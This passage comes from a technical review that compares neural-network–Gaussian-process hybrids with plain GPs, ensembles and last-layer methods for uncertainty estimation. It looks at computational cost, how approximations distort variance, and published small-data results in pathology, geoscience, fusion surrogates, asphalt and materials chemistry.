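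Meleti and Nirschl say the two plaque datasets are inherently hard to separate because they share a task and class labels. The low AUROC may be harmless if the model classifies the new plaques correctly, since there is then no need to flag them. It would be a serious failure if accuracy dropped on the second dataset, but the study does not report it. Changes of this sort, such as a different stain or scanner, are probably much more common in a working laboratory than a heart slide among the blood samples.

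On the models' own test images, SNGP made almost no difference. For blood cells, ECE went from 0.004 to 0.003 and accuracy from 98.4% to 98.1%. For plaques, ECE went from 0.006 to 0.005 and accuracy stayed at 98.5%. These 0.001 differences in ECE are too small to mean anything here because the measure is so biased for well-calibrated models.

### When test inputs resemble the training data

The pathology networks were already well calibrated on familiar images, so there was little to improve. A controlled comparison suggests that good calibration on familiar inputs is common. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) generated points in a plane from two overlapping classes, so they knew the true class probability everywhere. They trained six classifiers on 250 to 10,000 points. Four were networks: an ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, Monte Carlo dropout,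 and evidential deep learning, in which the network outputs the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities. The other two were a GP classifier and a Dirichlet process mixture model, which estimates the density of each class.

All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where the training points were dense. Far from the training data, the four network methods gave probabilities near 1 for one class, almost always with an uncertainty close to zero, while the GP classifier gave about 0.5 with high uncertainty. Averaging over an ensemble did not help, because networks with piecewise-linear activations become linear far enough from the data and the ensemble members agree there. Replacing these activations with a bounded function raised the uncertainty, but not consistently across datasets.

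In the thin outer region of one of the two main datasets, the GP was less well calibrated than the networks. The true probabilities there were close to 1, and the networks' extrapolation matched them almost perfectly, while the GP stayed closer to 0.5. When Grefsrud and colleagues gave both classes the same distribution, the GP correctly predicted a probability of 0.5, but its fitted signal variance headed towards zero as data accumulated, and it reported almost no uncertainty anywhere. They tested no GP on network features and warn against generalising beyond their simple datasets, so their results are evidence about GPs and networks separately, not about the two combined.

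For test inputs that resemble the training data, distance awareness therefore has little effect on average calibration and is a poor reason to choose a hybrid. It might still help rank individual predictions by uncertainty, especially on small data, where even ordinary test inputs can fall into gaps between the few training examples. Van Amersfoort and colleagues provide some evidence for this in a test on about 750 infants from a health programme. The model predicted how much each child would benefit from treatment and passed the cases with the most uncertain predictions to an expert.

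Referring a random 10% of cases to an expert left the constrained hybrid with an error of 0.91 on the rest. Referring the most uncertain 10% instead reduced the error to 0.48. For an ensemble of five networks, the error fell from 1.14 to 0.76. A harder test had a shift between training and test children and referred half the cases. There, choosing cases by uncertainty rather than at random reduced the hybrid's error from 1.63 to 1.05 and the ensemble's from 1.74 to 1.19. A single network with dropout improved proportionally more, from 2.2 to 1.2, but its initial error was higher.

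The comparison did not include a plain GP or the same hybrid without the constraint, so it cannot show which part of the design accounts for the hybrid's performance. A plain GP would have been an easy baseline to add with 750 examples and ordinary tabular inputs. It measures distance between the inputs themselves, so feature collapse cannot occur.

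## What the Gaussian process costs, and what cheaper versions give up

People often choose a GP head over an ensemble because it needs one trained network instead of five. But the computation an exact GP needs grows quickly with the training set, and many hybrids replace it with an approximation that needs less but gives different error bars. A GP head also treats the network's weights as known, so even an exact GP may give error bars that are too narrow.

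### The arithmetic of an exact GP

Factorizing the kernel matrix for $n$ training examples takes about $n^3/3$ arithmetic operations, and storing it in double precision takes $8n^2$ bytes. Computing the gradient also requires the inverse of the matrix, which brings the total to about $n^3$ operations at every step of joint training.

The last column of the table assumes 10,000 steps, as in Ober and colleagues' experiment on the 200-point curve, and a processor that performs $10^{11}$ operations per second, which a good laptop can do.

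| Training examples | One factorization | Memory | Matrix algebra over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $4 \times 10^7$ operations | 2 MB | 13 seconds |
| 5,000 | $4 \times 10^{10}$ operations | 200 MB | 3.5 hours |
| 50,000 | $4 \times 10^{13}$ operations | 20 GB | 145 days |

A GP on a frozen network has only a few settings to fit. Fitting them on 5,000 examples takes about two minutes if it requires a hundred steps.

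On images, the network usually takes far more computation than the GP. An 18-layer residual network of the kind people train on CIFAR-10 performs roughly $10^9$ operations to process one small photograph, and a training step takes about three times as many per photograph. A step on 500 photographs therefore takes about $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ operations in the network and $1.25 \times 10^8$ in the GP, so the GP adds less than 0.01% to the computation. Even with 5,000 photographs, it adds about 1%.

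### What the approximations do to the variance

Most approximations avoid the $n \times n$ matrix by summarising the data with $r$ reference points or $r$ features, where $r$ is much smaller than $n$. Each step that uses all the data then takes about $nr^2 + r^3$ operations. The table uses typical values of $r$ from the experiments in this and earlier sections.

| Method | 500 examples | 50,000 examples |
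|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | $1.3 \times 10^8$ | $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 1,000 inducing points | $1.5 \times 10^9$ | $5 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 1,024 random Fourier features | $1.6 \times 10^9$ | $5 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 64 neural features | $2 \times 10^6$ | $2 \times 10^8$ |

With 500 examples, approximations that use the usual number of inducing points or random features take about ten times as much computation as the exact GP. They are useful on small data only when the exact GP is unavailable, as in classification.

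Inducing points keep the chosen kernel but pass all information from the data through the function's values at $m$ reference points. Let $K_{mm}$ be the kernel matrix of these points, $k_m$ the vector of their kernel values with a new input $x_*$, and $S$ the covariance of the function's values at the points after training. The variance is

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_m^\top K_{mm}^{-1} k_m + k_m^\top K_{mm}^{-1} S K_{mm}^{-1} k_m.$$

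The first two terms give the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the function's exact values at the inducing points. The third term adds our uncertainty about those values. Far from all the inducing points, the variance returns to the prior variance, which is what we want for unfamiliar inputs.

Near the data, the accuracy of the approximation depends on where the inducing points are. In the example with one observation at $x = 0$ and noise variance 0.1, a single inducing point at $x = 1$ gives variances of 0.71 at $x = 0$ and 0.21 at $x = 1$, while the exact values are 0.09 and 0.67. The approximation is therefore much too uncertain at the observation and too confident at the inducing point. Moving the inducing point to $x = 0$ recovers the exact values.

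Training normally moves the inducing points to better places and also fits a normal distribution over the function's values at those points. In a hybrid with ten features and 100 inducing points, the points have 1,000 coordinates, and the distribution has 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances. That is 6,150 extra numbers, which is a lot to fit with 200 labelled examples.

KISS-GP, the grid method from the 2015 paper on deep kernel learning, interpolates between grid points, which lowers the prior variance there. With linear interpolation, the variance halfway between two grid points is 0.80 instead of 1 if they are one length scale apart, and 0.998 if they are a tenth of a length scale apart.

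A fine grid is practical only with few features, because 100 points per feature makes 10,000 points for two features and $10^{10}$ for five. Interpolation also doesn't work for feature values outside the grid. If the software clips those values to the edge, an unfamiliar input moves closer to the training data and its variance comes out too low. *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* argues that grid methods do not improve on variational inducing points for general problems with a single output.

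Random Fourier features, which SNGP uses, only approximate the kernel. With 1,024 of them, two inputs that should be uncorrelated typically get a kernel value of about 0.03 or −0.03 instead of 0, and these errors add up over the training set. Suppose 200 training points are all far from each other and from a new input. In regression with a noise variance of 0.1, the exact variance at the new input is 1, while the approximation gives about 0.82. With many more widely spread points, the approximate variance would fall much further.

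### A network as the kernel

*Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* takes a simpler approach and replaces the ordinary kernel with a dot product of neural network features. The network maps each input to 64 features, so the model is a Bayesian last layer with a $64 \times 64$ matrix to invert. The network is trained by maximising the marginal likelihood.

The smallest regression dataset in its benchmark, Poletele, has 3,875 training points. Training took 7 seconds, compared with 180 seconds for a variational GP with 1,000 inducing points and 36 seconds for a GP that uses only the nearest training points. Predicting one new point took 4 microseconds, compared with 25 microseconds for the variational GP and 17 milliseconds for the nearest-point GP. The mean squared error was also the lowest, at 0.021, compared with 0.029 and 0.025 for the other two.

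The paper proves that the predictions converge to the true function as the number of examples and the number of features both grow without limit. On a small dataset, however, 64 features can leave little variance for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose we scale every feature vector to length 1, an option the paper suggests, and the features of 200 training examples are spread evenly over the 64 directions. With a noise variance of 0.1 and a prior variance of 1 for each output weight, the variance is then $0.1/(200/64 + 0.1) \approx 0.03$ for every input, familiar or not. With 3,875 examples, it is 0.002. Real features are spread less evenly, so some directions keep a higher variance, but an unfamiliar input gets a wide error bar only if its features point in one of those directions.

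The paper reports regression errors but doesn't score the error bars, on the grounds that a recalibration step largely determines calibration, whichever GP method comes before it. This step divides each squared error on some held-out points by the predicted variance, averages the results, and multiplies all the variances by this average, $\alpha$. If the errors are on average twice as large as the stated standard deviations, $\alpha$ is about 4. The experiments held out 1,000 points for this, which is impossible with 200 labels, but 50 points are enough to estimate $\alpha$ to within about 20% if the errors are normally distributed. Because $\alpha$ is a single factor, it corrects only the average width of the intervals and can't widen them for unfamiliar inputs while narrowing them for familiar ones.

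### Is the last layer enough?

All the cheap designs above treat the features as known. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether this matters. It starts from a trained network $\hat f$ with weights $\hat\theta$ and approximates the effect of small changes to the weights by a straight line:

$$\tilde f(\theta, x) = \hat f(x) + J(x)(\theta - \hat\theta).$$

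Here $J(x)$ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights. With a normal prior on the weights, this is a GP whose mean function is the trained network and whose kernel is $J(x)J(x')^\top$.

The study compares two versions. In the last-layer version, only the output weights can vary, so $J(x)$ is the feature vector and the kernel is the linear one of a Bayesian last layer. In the full version, all the weights can vary, and the kernel is the neural tangent kernel, which equals the last-layer kernel plus a contribution from the earlier layers. For the tiny network $f(x) = v\,w\,x$ with both weights equal to 1, the last-layer kernel is $xx'$ and the full kernel is $2xx'$. These differ only in scale, so doubling the prior variance of $v$ in the last-layer version would make them equal. In a real network, the earlier layers can also change the kernel's shape.

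The theoretical part compares the marginal likelihoods of the two GPs for networks with random weights, as the number of examples and the layer widths grow in proportion. When the layers are much wider than the number of examples, both kernels reach the best possible value with suitable regularisation. The last layer does worse only when there are far more examples than units in a layer. The study's example is a 50-layer residual network on the ImageNet photographs, with 1.28 million training images and 2,048 last-layer features. A laboratory with 200 examples and a few hundred features is closer to the wide-layer case.

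This is weak support for using the last layer alone, because the theorem also assumes that the targets are random numbers unrelated to the inputs. The best possible marginal likelihood is then that of a model that treats every target as independent noise, so the theorem compares how closely each kernel can approximate that model. It doesn't show which kernel gives better error bars when the inputs help predict the targets.

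The study also reports that training reverses the last layer's disadvantage, but this result is nearly automatic. Once the network fits its training targets, the data-fit term is close to zero and only the log-determinant matters. The full kernel is the last-layer kernel plus a positive semidefinite term, so its log-determinant is at least as large, and the last-layer kernel should score at least as well at the same settings.

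The experiments are better evidence. The researchers compared the two versions on nine regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that many of these papers use, and trained on 70% of each dataset. The table gives the test error, in units of the targets' standard deviation, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL), with the NLL's spread over ten runs (three for Song). Lower is better for both measures.

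| Dataset | Error, full | Error, last layer | NLL, full | NLL, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 0.042 | 0.043 | −1.56 ± 2.32 | −2.20 ± 1.21 |
| Energy | 0.047 | 0.042 | −2.40 ± 0.21 | −2.56 ± 0.19 |
| Concrete | 0.330 | 0.310 | −0.32 ± 0.50 | −0.56 ± 0.22 |
| Wine | 0.789 | 0.796 | 0.28 ± 0.07 | 0.31 ± 0.07 |
| Kin8nm | 0.252 | 0.247 | −0.80 ± 0.03 | −0.83 ± 0.02 |
| Power plant | 0.244 | 0.243 | −0.89 ± 0.02 | −0.90 ± 0.03 |
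| Naval | 0.049 | 0.037 | −2.55 ± 0.13 | −2.66 ± 0.17 |
| Protein | 0.623 | 0.630 | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.25 ± 0.03 |
| Song | 0.839 | 0.829 | 0.65 ± 0.06 | 0.40 ± 0.02 |

The last layer had the better NLL on seven of the nine datasets, though most of the gaps are within the spread. Yacht has only 308 examples, and its spread is too large to tell the two methods apart.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The AUROC for using variance to separate wrong predictions from correct ones was 0.842 for the full version and 0.823 for the last-layer version, a difference smaller than the spread over five runs. The full version took 2.55 hours and used 71 GB of memory, while the last-layer version took 0.26 hours and used 21 GB.

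### The case that the features matter

Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, a paper at the same conference, argue the opposite, that a Bayesian last layer understates epistemic uncertainty. Their correction predicts the gradients of the earlier layers from the last-layer features $h$ with a linear map $A$, fitted by least squares. The full kernel is then approximately

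$$h^\top\left(I + A^\top A\right)h'.$$

This is the kernel of a Bayesian last layer whose output weights have prior covariance $I + A^\top A$ instead of $I$. The new prior is at least as wide in every direction, so the corrected variance is never smaller than the original.

The correction matters most where data are missing. Suppose there is one feature with $A = 1$, one observation at $h = 1$ and a noise variance of 0.1. The correction doubles the prior variance from 1 to 2, but raises the variance at $h = 1$ only from 0.091 to 0.095. In a direction with no observations, the variance would double. With 200 examples and 500 features, there are at least 300 such directions, so the correction might help on small datasets. However, the least-squares formula for $A$ requires at least as many examples as features, so a small dataset would need a narrow last layer or some extra regularisation.

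Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues tested the correction on five regression datasets, averaging over 20 random seeds. The table gives the NLL (lower is better). The targets are in their original units, so the values aren't comparable with those in the table above. The variational last layer is also a Bayesian last layer, but it learns its network and its output distribution together.

| Dataset | Bayesian last layer | Variational last layer | Corrected last layer | Dropout | Ensemble | Plain GP |
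|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.78 | 2.75 | 2.61 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.84 |
| Concrete | 3.39 | 3.19 | 3.10 | 3.19 | 3.15 | 3.24 |
| Energy | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.80 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Power | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 2.75 | 2.89 |
| Wine | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The correction improved on the ordinary last layer every time. The variational last layer also ignores uncertainty in the features, yet it matched the corrected one on Energy and Power and came close on unfamiliar inputs. When models trained on red wines had to flag white ones, the AUROC was 0.88 for the ordinary last layer, 0.95 for the variational one and 0.96 for the corrected one. In a test that required exploring risky choices to find a rare high reward, the corrected and variational versions lost similar amounts at the hardest setting (21.8 and 24.4), while the ordinary last layer lost 55.8. Much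 of what the ordinary last layer gets wrong can therefore be fixed without modelling uncertainty in the earlier layers.

The two papers probably disagree less than they seem to, because the overall scale of the variance explains part of the gap. The theorem of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues compares the last-layer and full-network variances at the same prior scale for the weights. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* instead tunes the scale for each version separately on validation data. On a toy problem with 20 training points, it uses a scaling factor of $\sqrt{2000}$ for the last layer and $\sqrt{200}$ for the full network. This is consistent with the last layer's variance being too small but having roughly the right shape. A user could correct the scale with a small validation set, but without one the last layer's intervals may well be too narrow.

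Other objections are harder to answer by rescaling. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) points out that a variational last-layer classifier can express uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in the features, and says that it can't properly forecast uncertainty when data are sparse. A squared-exponential head can also express uncertainty around nonlinear boundaries.

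*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* raises an objection to both sides of the ICML dispute. Networks that start from different random weights can reach quite different solutions that fit the data about equally well. Both linearised models describe small changes around one trained network, so they leave out the other solutions. An ensemble samples several of them, which the survey gives as the reason ensembles usually have the best uncertainty estimates. There should be more of these differing solutions when labels are few. The five-dataset table only partly fits this account, since the ensemble beat the corrected last layer on Boston, Power and Wine but lost on Concrete and Energy.

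### Against ensembles and dropout

An ensemble of $M$ networks multiplies training time, storage and prediction time by $M$. Monte Carlo dropout with $M$ samples multiplies only prediction time by $M$, and a GP head instead adds some matrix algebra. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* measured the difference for a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, using ten samples or ensemble members per method. The AUROC columns show how well the uncertainty separates correct predictions from wrong ones, and from predictions on CIFAR-100 images, which the network has not seen.

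| Method | Time | Memory | AUROC, wrong predictions | AUROC, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised, last layer | 34 seconds | 10.5 GB | 0.922 | 0.896 |
| Linearised, all weights | 7.6 minutes | 22.0 GB | 0.906 | 0.896 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.1 minutes | 11.4 GB | 0.907 | 0.887 |
| Ensemble | 47.8 hours | 14.2 GB | 0.920 | 0.909 |

The comparison is skewed in favor of the single-network methods because the ensemble's time is mostly training, while the 34 seconds exclude training the first network. That training must have taken nearly five hours if each ensemble member took a tenth of the total. With training counted for both, the ensemble takes about ten times as long. Its gain is small, but it has the best score on unfamiliar images.

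On a small tabular dataset, the hybrid can lose its computational advantage over an ensemble. With 500 examples and a network of 5,400 weights, the size Ober and colleagues used for their curve, one training step takes about $1.6 \times 10^7$ operations for the network and $1.25 \times 10^8$ for an exact GP head. The hybrid's total is then well above the $8 \times 10^7$ of an ensemble of five. For prediction, one pass through the network takes about 11,000 operations and the exact GP variance about $n^2 = 250{,}000$, so the hybrid again needs more operations than five passes. But at this size either method makes a prediction in a few millionths of a second, so the difference has no practical importance. Needing only one pass through the network matters when the network is large or the answer has to come quickly.

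### Where the effort goes on small data

A hybrid trained on a few hundred examples mostly uses up the user's time and labels, because the user has to choose the size of the network, the number of features, the kernel, the learning rate, the batch size, when to stop, and whether to pretrain, freeze or constrain the network. An approximate GP adds the number of inducing points or random features. Monte Carlo dropout adds the dropout rate and the number of passes to the choices for an ordinary network, and an ensemble adds only the number of members.

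These network choices can matter more than the choice of GP method. *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* varied the network's depth on Poletele, its smallest regression dataset. The error was 0.031 with one hidden layer, 0.021 with two and 0.017 with four. These errors differ by more than those of the three GP methods in the paper's main comparison. Doubling the number of features from 64 to 128 raised the error from 0.021 to 0.028, though some of this increase could be chance because results varied between runs. The last-layer study also chose network settings separately for each regression dataset, varying the size, optimiser, weight decay and number of passes over the training data (from 50 to 1,500).

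Joint training makes the search for good settings harder because results can change with the random start, as they did for Ober and colleagues, so a single run can't reliably show how good a setting is. Trying 20 settings with three random starts each and five-fold cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest, five times over, takes 300 training runs. With 500 examples in total, each run trains on 400, and the matrix algebra for all 300 runs takes about half an hour at the speed assumed above. An approximation ten times faster would therefore save less than half an hour.

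Using a single validation set instead would cut the number of runs, but it would leave few labels for comparing models. With 200 labelled examples, a user might hold out 40. Even for a perfectly calibrated regression model with normal errors, the average NLL on 40 points has a standard error of about 0.11. Comparing two models on the same points cancels some of this noise. But the corrected last layer improved NLL over the ordinary one by 0.17 on Boston, 0.04 on Power and 0.03 on Wine, so the user would often be unable to tell which was better.

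## Hybrids trained only on the small dataset

The fourth premise is that a few dozen to a few thousand labelled examples are enough to learn useful features. The hardest case is a laboratory with no other data. It must use the same labels to train the network, fit the GP's settings, decide when to stop training and check the error bars, so holding some back for checking leaves fewer to train the network.

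### Half a million weights for a thousand rows

Zinage, Mondal and Sarkar (2024), in *DKL-KAN*, compared plain GPs with hybrids on 15 public regression datasets. The smallest, Solar, has 1,066 rows and 10 inputs. On Solar, the plain GP had 13 parameters to fit, including a length scale for each input. The ordinary hybrid had 536,657, nearly all in a network with hidden layers of 1,000, 500 and 50 units and two output features. They split each dataset into five equal parts, trained on 90% of each part and averaged the results, which for Solar means about 190 training rows and 21 test rows per part.

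The paper's own hybrid was built on a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a separate curve for every connection, whereas an ordinary network learns its weights and keeps its activation functions fixed. For the same layout, a Kolmogorov–Arnold network has about ten times as many parameters, or 5.4 million on Solar. The table gives the root mean squared error on the eight smallest datasets, with the standard deviation over partitions.

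| Dataset | Rows | Inputs | Plain GP | Ordinary hybrid | Kolmogorov–Arnold hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1,066 | 10 | 1.07 ± 0.32 | 1.41 ± 0.36 | 1.04 ± 0.20 |
| Airfoil | 1,503 | 5 | 2.83 ± 0.85 | 3.67 ± 0.67 | 2.21 ± 0.42 |
| Wine | 1,599 | 11 | 0.55 ± 0.08 | 0.63 ± 0.15 | 0.53 ± 0.07 |
| Gas | 2,565 | 128 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.15 ± 0.04 | 0.15 ± 0.03 |
| Skillcraft | 3,338 | 19 | 0.27 ± 0.04 | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 0.27 ± 0.04 |
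| SML | 4,137 | 26 | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 1.18 ± 0.17 | 0.69 ± 0.11 |
| Parkinsons | 5,875 | 20 | 3.85 ± 2.93 | 11.72 ± 10.78 | 6.27 ± 2.14 |
| Pumadyn | 8,192 | 32 | 0.29 ± 0.00 | 1.20 ± 0.30 | 0.83 ± 0.26 |

The ordinary hybrid had a higher error than the plain GP on seven of the eight datasets. The Kolmogorov–Arnold hybrid beat the GP on five, but always by less than the GP's standard deviation, and it did much worse on Parkinsons and Pumadyn. The learning rate of 0.075, which is high for a network of that size, may explain part of the ordinary hybrid's error. The number of weights doesn't fully explain the results, since a smaller Kolmogorov–Arnold network, with about 436,000 parameters on Solar, was never more accurate than the large one on these eight datasets.

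Zinage and colleagues did not score the error bars on these datasets, but they plotted them for a step function. They drew the 100 training inputs from a standard normal distribution, so almost none lay outside −3 to 3. The ordinary hybrid's error bars stayed narrow everywhere between −5 and 5, while the Kolmogorov–Arnold hybrid's widened where data were missing, as they should. A single function with one input variable is weak evidence for either design.

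### Forty-four core samples

Adamu, Alhussian and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed gaussian process regression for reproducible and uncertainty-aware CO2 injectivity prediction*, worked with much less data, 44 laboratory measurements on sandstone. When engineers pump carbon dioxide into porous rock, loose particles clog the pores and the rock accepts less gas. The researchers predicted the percentage loss from 12 inputs. Four were measured: the water's salinity, the flow rate, the concentration of particles and their size relative to the pores. The other eight were combinations and transformations of these.

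The study reports that deep kernel learning had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.15, against 0.026 for a plain GP, which may be a warning about hybrids. But the only evidence is one sentence about preliminary experiments. The paper gives no architecture, training procedure, accuracy or table for the hybrid, and does not state whether the hybrid's error bars were too narrow or too wide.

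For regression, the researchers computed ECE as the average gap between the nominal and observed coverage of the intervals, over 15 confidence levels. With 44 independent predictions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.05 by chance. A value above 0.15 would therefore be a real sign of miscalibration if it came from the same leave-one-out predictions as the GP's value, but the paper doesn't confirm that it did.

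The comparisons it documents properly are more useful. In leave-one-out tests, where a model trains on 43 samples and predicts the remaining one, linear regression had an $R^2$ of 0.965 (1 is perfect). The plain GP had 0.940, boosted decision trees 0.94 and an ensemble of five neural networks 0.86. Linear regression did well because the researchers had built the features by hand. One feature multiplies salinity, particle size and particle concentration, which together drive the clogging. Without this feature, a network would have to learn that product from the 44 samples.

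A plain GP also predicts poorly with so few samples. When the researchers removed the five samples with the highest salinity and largest particles, the fitted length scale fell from 15.0 to 6.9, and the GP underestimated all five. It predicted losses of 50% to 71%, but the measured losses were 54% to 94%. The researchers also report a 95% interval of 34.8% to 72.2% for one extreme combination of salinity and particle size. All four measurements at that combination are above the interval, between 78% and 94%, though the interval may refer to a different flow rate or particle concentration.

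The dataset is also too small for choosing a network architecture reliably. In repeated five-fold cross-validation, each test fold has about nine samples, and the GP's $R^2$ ranged from 0.64 to 0.99 on 95% of the folds. With that much variation, only a very large difference in performance between two architectures would be detectable.

### Standing in for a plasma simulation

The most favourable evidence on small datasets comes from fusion research. TGLF is a program that computes how turbulence carries heat and particles out of a hot plasma. It is slow, so researchers train fast models, called surrogates, to imitate its output.

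In *Transport model surrogates via Gaussian process regression with neural network kernels*, Honda, Narita and Maeyama (2025) trained surrogates on 2,700 TGLF samples, and then on only 40. When they put the surrogates into a program that solves for the plasma's temperature, a GP with a "deep kernel" still reproduced TGLF's temperature profiles when trained on 40 samples, but an ordinary neural network failed to.

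The deep kernel is the fixed kernel of an infinitely wide network, like the guide that Achituve and colleagues used. It has no feature extractor to train, so this result is not evidence for learned features. With 2,700 samples, GPs with ordinary Matérn kernels, which assume slightly rougher functions than the squared exponential does, also reproduced the profiles. The paper shows no Matérn result for 40 samples.

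One test used a function of two inputs that varies much faster with one input than with the other. With 100 noisy points, a squared-exponential GP with a single length scale for both inputs had an $R^2$ of 0.856, and the two deep kernels had 0.974 and 0.963. With a separate length scale for each input, the squared-exponential GP reached 0.977.

In a later paper, *High-accuracy transport model surrogates via deep kernel learning in Gaussian process regression*, Honda, Maeyama and Narita (2026) do learn the features. They had about 4,800 samples with 23 inputs and four outputs, all close to the path that a solver took towards its solution. Conventional neural surrogates for TGLF train on about a million samples. The feature extractor was tiny, with one hidden layer of 32 units, 16 output features and about 1,300 weights in total. They also used weight decay and spectral normalisation.

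The hybrid's $R^2$ was between 0.963 and 0.999 on the four outputs, but the solver failed to converge when it used the hybrid in place of TGLF. Flows are tiny near the centre of the plasma, and errors too small to affect $R^2$ were large enough there to prevent convergence. To fix this, the researchers trained a separate model for the core, with about 180 extra samples and rescaled outputs. The combined model matched TGLF's profiles more closely than an ordinary network did, but that network had no separate core model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the GP.

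In a separate conference abstract, Honda and colleagues (2026) compare a hybrid of this kind with a plain GP that uses a standard Matérn kernel. The hybrid raised $R^2$ from 0.964 to 0.988 for the heat flow carried by electrons and from 0.949 to 0.984 for that carried by ions. This cut the unexplained variance by about two thirds. But the abstract doesn't state the sample size, the size of the network, or whether the Matérn kernel had a length scale for each input. In the test with two inputs, using a separate length scale for each input was enough to raise the squared-exponential kernel's $R^2$ by 0.12.

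Neither paper tests how accurate the error bars are. The samples also come from successive steps of an optimiser, so if the researchers chose the test samples at random, most would have close neighbours in the training set.

### Asphalt at many temperatures

Khadijeh, Kasbergen and colleagues (2025), in *Combining deep neural networks and Gaussian processes for asphalt rheological insights*, used a hybrid to predict the stiffness of bitumen, the binder in road surfaces. The hybrid's $R^2$ for stiffness was 0.997 for pure binder, using 11 inputs, and 0.993 for binder mixed with mineral filler, using 13. For fresh binder, they report a prediction error of 0.031% with the hybrid, compared with 22.7% with a standalone network.

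An error of 0.031% is probably smaller than the scatter between repeated measurements on the same instrument. It may depend more on how the researchers averaged the errors or split the data than on how well the hybrid would predict a new binder. Most of the inputs, such as chemical composition and hardness, are the same for every measurement of a binder sample, and only the test temperature and frequency vary. If measurements of one sample appear in both the training and test sets, the model only has to interpolate along a smooth curve, which a GP does very well without a network. The data for binder with filler came from a computer model, so noise did little to limit accuracy there.

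The abstract describes binder datasets as small but doesn't give their size. Its main comparison is with the standalone network rather than a plain GP, and it reports no score for the error bars.

### Graph networks with a GP head

Chemists have tried hybrids on atomic structures, which a plain GP cannot take as raw input. *Methods for comparing uncertainty quantifications for material property predictions* (2019) compared several ways of estimating the uncertainty of predicted adsorption energies, which measure how strongly a molecule sticks to a surface. The best was a GP on features from a convolutional network.

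In *Deep graph kernel learning for material & atomic level uncertainty quantification*, Mamun, Yang and Yue (2026) ran a larger comparison on the same kind of problem. They used a graph network, which represents atoms as nodes and passes information between neighbours. Their data were about 37,000 structures from the CatHub database and 46,000 from OC20, and they trained on 70% of each. These training sets are well beyond small data, so the results are a best case for learning features without outside data.

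They tested two hybrids. One applied the GP to a single feature vector for the whole structure, and the other applied it to each atom's features and added up the results. The table gives the mean absolute error, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the fraction of true values within one predicted standard deviation of the prediction, which should be 0.68. All the methods used SchNet, a type of graph network.

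| Method | CatHub error (eV) | CatHub NLL | CatHub coverage | OC20 error (eV) | OC20 NLL | OC20 coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP on whole structure | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.30 | 0.72 |
| GP on each atom | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 4.96 | 0.36 |
| Evidential network | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.78 | 0.97 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.16 | 4.50 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 34.07 | 0.16 |

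Mamun and colleagues conclude that the hybrids are better calibrated but somewhat less accurate. On CatHub, the ensemble's error was less than half that of either hybrid. Its NLL was also better on average, though it varied a lot from run to run, and its coverage was nearly right. The paper's strongest evidence for the hybrids' calibration on CatHub is a "miscalibration area" of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for the ensemble. But this measure cannot exceed 1 as the paper defines it, and the reported values go up to 2.54, so it is safer to rely on coverage.

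On OC20, the ensemble's error bars were far too narrow. But the *Supporting Information for Deep Graph Kernel Learning* (2026) shows that the ensemble's standard deviation included only the disagreement between its five members, without the noise term that a GP always fits. If the ensemble's errors are roughly normal, a mean absolute error of 0.48 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.60. Using 0.60 as the error bar for every prediction would give an NLL of about 0.91, better than both hybrids. The researchers could have estimated this error bar from their 4,600 validation structures.

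The same calculation gives 1.27 and 1.08 for the two hybrids, almost exactly the NLLs they achieved. By NLL, their input-dependent error bars were little better than a constant one.

The hybrids were also at a disadvantage because Mamun and colleagues set their options from experience, while searching over 25 configurations for each competing method. A full search for the hybrids would have taken too much computation. The hybrids were also hard to train. The researchers had to give the network a learning rate a hundred times lower than the GP's, normalise the features to prevent collapse, and go back to earlier weights whenever the calculation failed. They stopped training when the validation loss had not improved for five passes, which is only reliable with plenty of validation data.

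On structures with unfamiliar catalysts or molecules, the AUROC was 0.57 to 0.60 for the GP on whole structures, 0.73 to 0.79 for the ensemble and 0.84 to 0.88 for the GP on each atom. So whether the GP received features of each atom or of the whole structure made more difference than having a GP. The study did not include a plain GP on standard numerical descriptions of atomic surroundings, although Mamun and colleagues used such descriptions to check how novel each atom was.

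### Choosing the next experiment

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best input to an expensive experiment by repeatedly fitting a model to the results so far and using its mean and variance to choose the next input. It usually involves very few data points, and poor error bars waste experiments. *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) compared plain GPs, deep kernel learning, ensembles and several kinds of Bayesian neural network on this task. Wilson co-invented deep kernel learning, but the study proposed no new method and was intended to be neutral.

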